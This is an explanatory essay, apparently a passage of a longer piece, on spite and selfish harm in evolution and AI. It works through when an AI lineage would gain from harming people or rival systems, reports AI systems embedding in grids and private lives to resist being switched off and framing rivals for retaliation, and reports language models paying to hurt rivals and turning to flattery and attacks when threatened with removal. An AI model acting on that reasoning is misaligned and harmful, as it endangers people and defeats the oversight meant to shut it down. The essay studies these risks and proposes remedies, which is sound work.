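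Wyatt and colleagues describe the result in two ways. If we count the genes of both species, the helpers are altruistic towards the other species. If we count only the genes of the helper's own species, they are altruistic towards their own relatives, who will later live beside more helpful partners. Neither description can be shown mathematically to be better, but the second is always possible, so the team agrees with Darwin that selection never produces a trait purely for another species' good.

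The bacterium *Wolbachia* harms animals of another species by making infected male insects sterilise uninfected females. It passes to the next generation only through eggs, so the bacteria in a male have no offspring to lose. The biologist L. D. Hurst called this spiteful in 1991, but Foster and colleagues leave open whether such terms should apply between species. If they do, the uninfected female has a Q of zero because she does not carry the bacterium. The differences between a bacterium and an insect do not affect this value.

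The result is similar when the victims are humans, with a Q of zero. Suppose a power grid supplies enough electricity for 2,000 AI copies. People use half of it for other things, and lineages A, B and C from the previous section use the rest to run 600, 300 and 100 copies. A gives up one copy to deprive either B or the people of enough power for five. The remaining users then take up the freed power, enough for six copies, in proportion to their shares.

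| Who loses five units | A's copies afterwards | A's share of the grid | A's share of all AI copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no attack) | 600 | 30% | 60% |
| Lineage B | 600.8 | 30.04% | 60.26% |
| People | 600.8 | 30.04% | 59.96% |

If everyone on the grid belongs to the reference population, A has a share of 0.3. Its R to either a member of B or a human is −0.3/0.7, or −0.43. A gains 0.8 copies by attacking either one, so whether the target is an AI or a human makes no difference.

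The last column shows the result when the reference population contains only AI systems. Attacking people then reduces A's share, because B and C take up some of the freed power without giving anything up. Humans no longer count in Hamilton's rule, and the AI systems that benefit have an average R of zero, so only A's cost remains. A's disposition therefore becomes slightly rarer among AI systems, even though A has more copies and people have less power.

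This second count is the right one for predicting which dispositions spread among AI systems, and under it, costly attacks on people are harder to explain than costly attacks on rival AI systems. If A could keep all six units for itself, it would do better, with 605 of 1,005 AI copies, or 60.2%.

### What harming people would free

Some animals kill competitors of other species. In Atlas of Science's *Prairie dogs kill ground squirrels to improve reproductive success*, John Hoogland and Charles Brown describe a six-year study of white-tailed prairie dogs in Colorado. They saw 101 killings of Wyoming ground squirrels, and *Prairie dogs found to kill competing squirrels* (2016) reports that they also found 62 carcasses of probable victims. A prairie dog typically bit a squirrel for one to three minutes, left the body and went back to grazing. Nursing mothers did 79% of the killing, and 96%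 of the victims were juveniles.

Females that killed at least two squirrels raised three times as many offspring over their lives as females that killed none, according to Science News' *It's an herbivore-kill-herbivore world*. The study was observational, so strong females may have been better at both killing and raising young. A longer life would also give a female more time for both, but Hoogland and Brown found that the number of kills predicted lifetime success better than longevity did. If the killing caused any of the difference, it was selfish harm as Patel and colleagues define it.

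The ground squirrels and their killers are both burrowing rodents that live in the same meadows and eat almost the same plants. *Killing behaviors in rodents* also attributes grasshopper mice's killing of other rodents mainly to competition. The mice often eat their victims, but in one analysis of droppings from wild mice, all had eaten insects and only 3% had eaten small mammals. An AI lineage's closest competitor would likewise be another AI lineage, which needs the same processors. Human needs overlap only partly with those of AI systems, much as distantly related bacteria may live on different foods.

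Electricity is the clearest overlap between what humans and AI lineages use. Power that people stop using can run more copies only if the grid can deliver it to a data centre with idle processors.

Chips are different because people own and make them. A lineage can run on a hijacked household device without removing its owner, who may not notice. In a data centre, the lineage's competitors are mostly the other programs that could use the machines. Chips also wear out, so a lineage that harmed the people who make them would reduce its future supply.

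Land that people gave up would not help an AI lineage run more copies until someone built a data centre or a power plant on it. People's use of land would therefore matter to a lineage that already controlled large construction projects, but hardly at all to a simple replicator running on smart TVs.

People supply attention. A lineage that runs because people use it, or because advertisers pay to reach its users, loses part of its support when a user dies. It could still gain by drawing people away from rival systems, or from their sleep and friends. This could harm people, but the lineage would need them alive.

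Much of the harm that AI lineages might do to people would be a side effect. *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict* (Stewart, Pilgrim and Raihani, 2024) gives the example of a motorist who leaves the engine running to keep a parked car comfortable. Other people breathe the fumes, but the motorist gains nothing from that harm and so has no reason to put effort into making the fumes worse. A lineage whose generators polluted a town would be in the same position. A lineage competing with people does gain when they stop using something it needs, but it would gain as much if they found a substitute. Neither case is spite if the copy that does the harm gains overall.

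### When people's losses are also the lineage's

So far the example has left out what people do for AI systems. Stewart and colleagues describe such relationships with a number called the stake, s, which measures how much a change in one party's fortunes affects the other, by any route. Giving the other party a benefit B at a cost C to oneself is worthwhile when sB > C. If s is negative, one party loses when the other prospers, and inflicting a harm h at a cost C is worthwhile when s < −C/h.

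These conditions look like Hamilton's rule with s in place of R, but the stake can change while relatedness stays fixed. Two footballers at the same club have a positive stake in each other during the season and a negative one when their national teams play each other. *Value of species and the evolution of conservation ethics* extends Hamilton's rule to other species in a similar way, using a "net ecological relatedness" that reflects return benefits. The other species doesn't have to do anything specific in return.

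Stewart and colleagues use "spite" for harm that also hurts the actor but is worthwhile because of a negative stake. But if we count effects over the actor's lifetime, such harm is selfish when the actor gains back more than it loses.

An AI lineage's stake in people could change from positive to negative. Suppose each person's work, such as repairing machines, keeps ten of the lineage's copies running. Each person also uses enough power to run four copies, and the lineage would get half of that power if the person were gone, enough for two copies. If machines gradually take over the maintenance, the lineage's stake in a person becomes negative once that person's work keeps fewer than two copies running.

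| Maintenance done by machines | Copies lost with each person | Copies gained from the person's power | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | −8 |
| 50% | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| 80% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 0 | 2 | +2 |

Each person adds 8 copies to the lineage at the start, when humans do all the work, and subtracts 2 at the end, when machines do it all, although humans have a Q of zero throughout. If the lineage also loses one copy for each person it removes, harming people gives it a net gain only once machines do more than 90% of the work.

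These figures assume that everyone is equally useful to a lineage, which is unrealistic. Stewart and colleagues note that the stake in a partner rises with the cost of replacing that partner. A lineage might lose almost nothing if one technician were replaced by another, but lose everything if there were no technicians left. Automating the repairs in one data centre would not end its dependence on people, because the spare parts come from factories, the factories need power and materials, and people work at every stage. A lineage that counted only the technicians it dealt with would greatly underestimate its stake in humanity.

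Hendrycks argues that AI systems will have reason to repay people's help only while people can benefit them, and that selection will favour systems that depend on us less. People may speed up this selection, since a system that needs fewer technicians is cheaper to run and its owners will want more copies of it. Systems that need less maintenance can still be under human control, however, since even a fully automated data centre can have an owner who decides what runs there.

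Dependence doesn't guarantee good treatment. Some fungi supply plants with phosphorus in exchange for carbon, but also suppress the plants' own ability to take up phosphorus, which makes the plants rely more on the trade. An AI lineage might likewise gain by making it hard for people to manage without it. Hendrycks suggests that some systems will embed themselves in power grids, financial systems and people's private lives, which would make them harder to switch off.

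### Retaliation

People can also retaliate, and even a small chance of this can outweigh the gain from an attack, as with the cluster's owner in the previous section. But whom people punish matters as much as how hard. Suppose A has 600 of 1,000 AI copies and attacks people. If they delete a tenth of A's copies, its share of the AI population falls from 60% to about 57%, a far larger change than any in its share in the power-grid example. If they delete a tenth of every lineage's copies instead, A still has 60%. Indiscriminate retaliation may deter a system that plans ahead and cares how many copies it has, but it does not select against the lineage responsible. It also gives B and C a reason to stop A or report it.

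Because people can favour one AI lineage over another, a lineage could use them against a rival. If lineage B harmed people and made lineage A look responsible, people might retaliate by transferring A's machines to B. This would work only if people could not tell which lineage had carried out the attack.

Retaliation can also turn harm done as a side effect into deliberate conflict. In the idling example, people who breathe the fumes may accept a loss to themselves to punish the motorist. Some motorists then begin to see these people as opponents and want to harm them. Stewart and colleagues give the example of "rolling coal", in which drivers pay thousands of dollars to make their diesel engines emit more smoke. An AI lineage that first harmed people only through pollution might similarly acquire a negative stake in those who tried to shut it down.

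A system that plans could also misjudge its stake in human welfare by treating all people alike. Suppose a lineage gains half a copy for each unit of welfare gained by the people who maintain it, and loses half a copy for each unit gained by its opponents. If 70% of people are maintainers and the rest are opponents, its average stake is +0.2 copies per unit of welfare. If the system wrongly estimates that only 20% are maintainers, it calculates a stake of −0.3. It would then give up as much as 0.3 of a copy for each unit of harm to people in general, and on average lose another 0.2 because most of the people it harmed were maintainers.

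## Spiteful motives without self-copying

The system in the last example harms people because it miscalculated. Another system might harm them because it wants them to fail, and it could have that motive without copying itself.

### Harm without malice, and malice that pays

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. This covers an agent that wants to harm everybody, but also one that only wants revenge or only hates a particular group.

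Evolved spite doesn't require a spiteful motive, since a bacterium that bursts to release a toxin doesn't want anything. The motive can also occur without evolved spite. A man might spend a week's wages ruining a neighbour's crop because he can't bear the neighbour's success. If this makes other people afraid to cheat him, his reputation may be worth more than the wages, and he may raise more children than he otherwise would have. The act would then be selfish in the biological sense, even if he never thought about his reputation.

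The same harmful act can have different motives. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* contrasts two experiments in which animals could take away a partner's food. Chimpanzees did so mostly after the partner had stolen from them, which looks like punishment. Capuchin monkeys did so when the partner had more food than they did, regardless of how the partner had got it, which looks like spite.

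A spiteful motive matters in AI because it makes destructive conflict more attractive. Suppose two agents can split ten units equally or fight over them, and a fight would destroy four. An agent with a 70% chance of winning the remaining six expects 4.2 units from fighting, so it should settle for five. But if it also counts each unit its rival gets as half a unit lost, fighting is worth 3.3 to it and settling only 2.5. Macé and colleagues add that agents tend to protect their own preferences from change, so a spiteful motive may outlast the training that produced it.

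### How training could produce spite

Macé and colleagues describe four ways spiteful motives could arise without self-copying. One is that spite works as a commitment device, making a threat believable. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses, but a refusal leaves both with nothing. If the sum is ten points, a responder that cares only about its own points should accept one. A responder that counts half of its rival's points as its own loss will refuse anything below four. A proposer who knows this will offer four, so the spiteful responder gets four points instead of one and never has to carry out its threat. In the economic models that Macé and colleagues cite, however, selection doesn't favour such preferences when other players can't observe them.

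More directly, training may reward agents for harming others. An agent that wants its rivals to do badly will then score well, whether or not anyone fears it.

AI systems could also learn spite by imitating people. Human demonstrations include retaliation that brings no benefit, and human negotiators often overestimate how far one side's gain is the other side's loss. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) asked 77 language models to complete sentences with openings such as "We are". The completions resembled human bias, which includes favouring one's own group and hostility towards others. A model gives up nothing by completing a sentence, so this is evidence of hostile language rather than of willingness to accept a loss in order to harm others.

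The remaining possibility is a failure of generalisation, in which an agent applies a lesson from training where it no longer makes sense. For example, agents might learn to punish any betrayal forever. If the threat works perfectly in training, no agent betrays another, the punishment never happens, and training cannot correct its severity. The first betrayal after training would then trigger the punishment. Human revenge may have a similar history. It probably evolved because it deters attacks, yet people in economic games take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again.

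The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* suggests another way for spite to generalise. It groups spitefulness with sadism and punitiveness as traits that may belong to a "persona", a bundle of tendencies that occur together in the text a model learns from. Training that brings out one trait may bring out the rest. Models trained only to exploit flaws in how developers score their work have sometimes become broadly malicious. If this explanation is right, a model could become spiteful even if none of its training tasks rewarded harm.

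### Rewarding the highest scorer

Suppose two agents would each score ten points, and each can take an action that costs its user one point and its rival three.

| Who uses the action | A's score | B's score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Only A | 9 | 7 | +2 |
| Only B | 7 | 9 | −2 |
| Both | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Whatever B does, using the action lowers A's score by one point but improves A's position relative to B by two. Using it therefore hurts A if developers reward agents for their absolute scores, but helps A if they keep whichever agent scores higher. When both agents use it, neither gains a lead and both score six instead of ten.

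If developers score each of N agents by its lead over the average of the others, an agent that gives up c points to take h from one rival raises its score when h exceeds (N − 1)c. Biologists get the same threshold for random harm in a small population, where relatedness is −1/(N − 1). Giving up one point to take three from a rival raises the agent's score in a group of two or three, leaves it unchanged in a group of four, and lowers it in any larger group.

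Keeping only the top scorer can reward harm in much larger groups if agents can choose their victims. In a group of ten, for example, the leader might have 11 points, the runner-up ten, and the rest eight or fewer. If the runner-up can give up one point to lower the leader's score by three, it can win by nine points to eight.

Harming rivals in this way is selfish if fitness means being kept and copied by the developers, since the attacker raises its own chance of selection. But the winner may still come out of training with a spiteful motive, because wanting rivals to do badly can help an agent win. An agent that only wants to win would behave identically in training. After training, when nobody is ranking the agents, only the spiteful one would still accept a loss to hurt others.

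### The degree of spite

*How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (Karev, 2024) describes how Morgan and Steiglitz formalized relative scoring in 2003. If gᵢⱼ is the payoff to strategy i when it meets strategy j, and xⱼ is the fraction of the population that plays j, then strategy i's average payoff is the sum of gᵢⱼxⱼ over all j. In the standard model, a strategy spreads if its average payoff is higher than the population's. Morgan and Steiglitz replaced the payoff with the payoff difference, gᵢⱼ − gⱼᵢ, so a strategy spreads by outscoring the opponents it meets.

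To cover cases in between, they used

gᵢⱼ − βgⱼᵢ,

where β runs from zero to one and measures the "degree of spite". At zero, selection acts on absolute payoffs, and at one it acts on the full difference. In the two-agent example, harming changes a player's score by −1 + 3β, so the harmful action spreads when β is greater than one-third. For any cost c and harm h the condition is −c + βh > 0. This is Hamilton's rule with β in place of −R, although the players' similarity to one another doesn't come into it.

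Karev also describes a model by Hilbe in which individuals interact and reproduce in random groups of size N within an infinite population. Rearranging Hilbe's formula gives a β of 1/(N − 1). In groups of two, β is 1, which is equivalent to full relative scoring, and in groups of 101 it is 0.01.

Karev then let populations with different values of β compete. In one prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player does better by defecting, though both would do better if both cooperated), the population with no spite won. In another, the most spiteful population won. This seems to be because players in the second game end up with negative payoffs, and subtracting a fraction of an opponent's negative payoff speeds up growth. Adding the same amount to every payoff would leave each player's best choice unchanged but could change which population wins, so these contests are poor evidence about how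 much spite would evolve.

### Spite that spreads by imitation

Spite can also spread when agents copy one another's behaviour. Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021), in *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, simulated populations of ten to 50 agents that learn whom to visit. In every round each agent visits one other, and each of the two either behaves normally or gives up some of its own payoff to harm the other. Agents return more often to partners who have given them good payoffs, and occasionally copy a partner whose average payoff per meeting is higher than their own. The team ran 200 simulations of a million rounds for each setting with 50 agents, half of them spiteful at the start. Spite took over reliably when the harm was large enough compared with what the spiteful agent gave up, and it could also spread from a single agent.

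A simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose a normal meeting gives each side one point, but an agent that harms its partner loses 0.2 points and makes the partner lose 0.8. Everyone prefers to visit harmless agents, so a lone spiteful agent picks a harmless partner, receives no visitors, and averages 0.8. Its victim typically has three meetings, two of them normal, and averages (1 + 1 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.73. This is lower than the attacker's average, so the victim copies the attacker. In this version, spite should spread when the victim's loss is more than three times the attacker's.

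The result depends on how agents measure success. The victim's total is 2.2 points and the attacker's is 0.8, because hardly any agents visit the attacker. When Fulker and colleagues made agents copy the agent with the highest total, spite died out quickly. Spite also failed to take over when agents were very slow to forget old partners.

Favouritism can have a similar effect in the ultimatum game. In *Prejudice driven spite*, Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025) call players spiteful if they offer little and demand a lot. In their main example, a spiteful player offers 10% and demands 50%, so two such players can never agree. Prejudiced players raise their offers to one another and lower their demands by the same amount. Once that amount reaches 20 percentage points, prejudiced spiteful players can make deals with one another while still offering outsiders only 10%, and spite abruptly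 becomes common.

Such refusals can help in the long run. *Stochastic ultimatum game* (Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty, 2026) models players who divide a renewable resource that they harvest only when they agree. If the resource grows slowly, spite dominates while it is scarce. The failed deals let the resource recover, and abundance then favours fair offers.

### What people do when harm costs money

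The online game used the same exchange rate as the two-agent example. Its 346 participants first earned points, which they knew would become a cash bonus. Each could then spend up to ten points to raise or lower an anonymous partner's score by three points for each point spent. The partner was really a computer program and could not respond.

Only 8.4% of participants reduced the partner's score, while 66.5% raised it and 25.1% left it alone. Some of the 8.4% may have misunderstood. Of the 16 who answered a question about what they had done, only nine correctly said they had lowered the score. Participants who had heard beforehand that earlier players were spiteful gave less than those who had heard that earlier players were generous, but still mostly gave.

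Several earlier experiments found much more spite than this one. In many of them, harming was free or participants could not choose to help, so those who wanted to act could only do harm. Experiments with mock auctions or scarce resources also found more spite, which fits the argument about relative scoring. But few researchers have run the same game with and without competition to isolate its effect.

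### How language models treat rivals

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, offered eight language models a choice among four pairs of scores, one for the model and one for a rival model. One set of options was 5 and 7, 4 and 1, 2 and −2, and −1 and −6. Choosing the second pair instead of the first lowers the model's score by one point and its rival's by six. The models chose once, then again after learning whether they were ahead or behind, and a third time after learning what the rival had supposedly picked. The team recorded 896 conversations for each set of options.

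The models differed widely. Llama 4 Maverick moved towards options that hurt both itself and the rival, Mistral Small 3.2 kept making cooperative choices, and Grok 3 mini put its own points first. In one conversation, a Qwen model gave up four points to lower its opponent's score after an aggressive move. However, the instructions presented the game as an evaluation and included who was leading. A model could reasonably have concluded that its task was to win, in which case giving up points to hurt the rival was good play rather than malice.

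Telling models that they are competing changes their language, too. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had four leading models debate, and in the competitive version warned them that only one could win and the loser would be removed from the platform. Another model rated the debaters for flattery, inflammatory tone, boasting and personal attacks. On persuasive essays, the combined score rose from 0.27 in an ordinary debate to 1.18 under threat, and fell to 0.71 when a judge gave fair comments on the work. On factual questions, the threat raised the score only from 0.07 to 0.19. Boasting contributed most to the increase, and it is competitive but doesn't require anyone to lose anything.

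*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) gives a clearer case of costly harm. Language models played a social dilemma with cooperative, neutral or aggressive attitudes, and ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies lowered its own payoff but lowered its opponent's more. With two of the three prompt styles, the aggressive strategy did worse than the others against every type of opponent, so a user who cared about payoffs would never choose it, though a tournament that rewarded margins of victory might favor it.

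Language models can also waste resources on punishment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) let agents pay to punish one another in a game where they contribute to a common fund. The option to punish didn't increase contributions at any model size. Some models punished the most conspicuous contributor in the first round, when they had nothing to avenge, while a model with 32 billion parameters tended to punish those who gave little. Punishing a generous player looks spiteful, but a model that misunderstands what punishment is for would do the same.

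### How language models treat copies

If language models favoured copies of themselves, they should be more generous when told that they are playing with one. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested this in a 20-round game. Each round, two players received ten points and decided how many to put into a pot, which grew by 60% before they shared it equally. The players were always different models, but in half of the games each was told that its partner was the same model.

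The effect depended on the instructions. When both players were told to prioritise the common good, GPT-4o contributed about 2.3 fewer points a round if it was also told it was playing itself. When it was told to maximise its own payoff and its partner had neutral instructions, being told it was playing itself raised its contribution by about 2.2 points. Long and Teplica then reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules every round and no longer asked for reasons. Almost all the differences shrank to less than one point, so the results are weak evidence for a stable preference for copies.

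Telling a model how similar the other player is has a stronger effect. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after seeing a similarity score between 0% and 100%, and collected ten answers for each score. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching to full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its answers at a score of 80%, but stopped cooperating at higher scores. GPT-4o mixed its choices throughout.

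The models' written reasoning points to self-interest rather than the family loyalty the title suggests. The reasoning is that a player who thinks the same way will probably make the same choice, so cooperating makes mutual cooperation likely. The agents in the earlier learning experiment were different, because their reward included part of their opponent's payoff. Defecting against a dissimilar player is not spiteful either, since it raises the defector's own payoff. A prisoner's dilemma can therefore reveal favouritism but not spite. The similarity signal is also easy to fake, since the Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that Kundu and colleagues had based on random noise.

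In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), knowing that the other player was a copy helped models in games where both players should make the same choice, but hurt them in games where the players needed to make different choices, because two copies tend to pick the same option. A low joint score between copies may therefore reflect a failure to coordinate rather than hostility.

### Changing the training

The obvious remedy is to score agents by absolute performance. Macé and colleagues also suggest replacing zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always another's loss, with tasks that teach the same skills. Developers could reward agents for benefiting others, remove needlessly vengeful examples from human data, and search for situations that provoke spite in order to penalise it.

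Absolute scoring doesn't remove every reason to do harm. If two agents compete for a limited resource within a task, one may raise its score by sabotaging the other. Some zero-sum training may also be worth keeping, such as debates in which AI systems expose flaws in each other's arguments for a human judge. It is also uncertain whether any of these changes would affect an AI's final goals. Motives that form early in training might persist, or later training might replace them with others that developers can't predict.

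A less spiteful agent might also be easier to exploit. In the ten-point ultimatum game, a responder that loses its spite can expect an offer of one point instead of four. Macé and colleagues think this effect would usually be small, because other agents may not know how spiteful an AI is or may have already committed to a strategy. They also expect the remedies to matter most when attempts to align an AI have failed, and people would have less reason to protect such an AI's bargaining position.

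Spite could have spread as a commitment device only if rivals can detect it. The objection that removing spite weakens an agent's bargaining position depends on the same condition. Even when removal does weaken its position, an agent could still deter rivals by punishing broken agreements when this is likely to change their behaviour.

Developers would then need to distinguish punishment from spite. Drawing on the online game, they could give the agent one anonymous chance to pay to impose a loss on another, with no ranking, no future dealings and an option to help at the same price.
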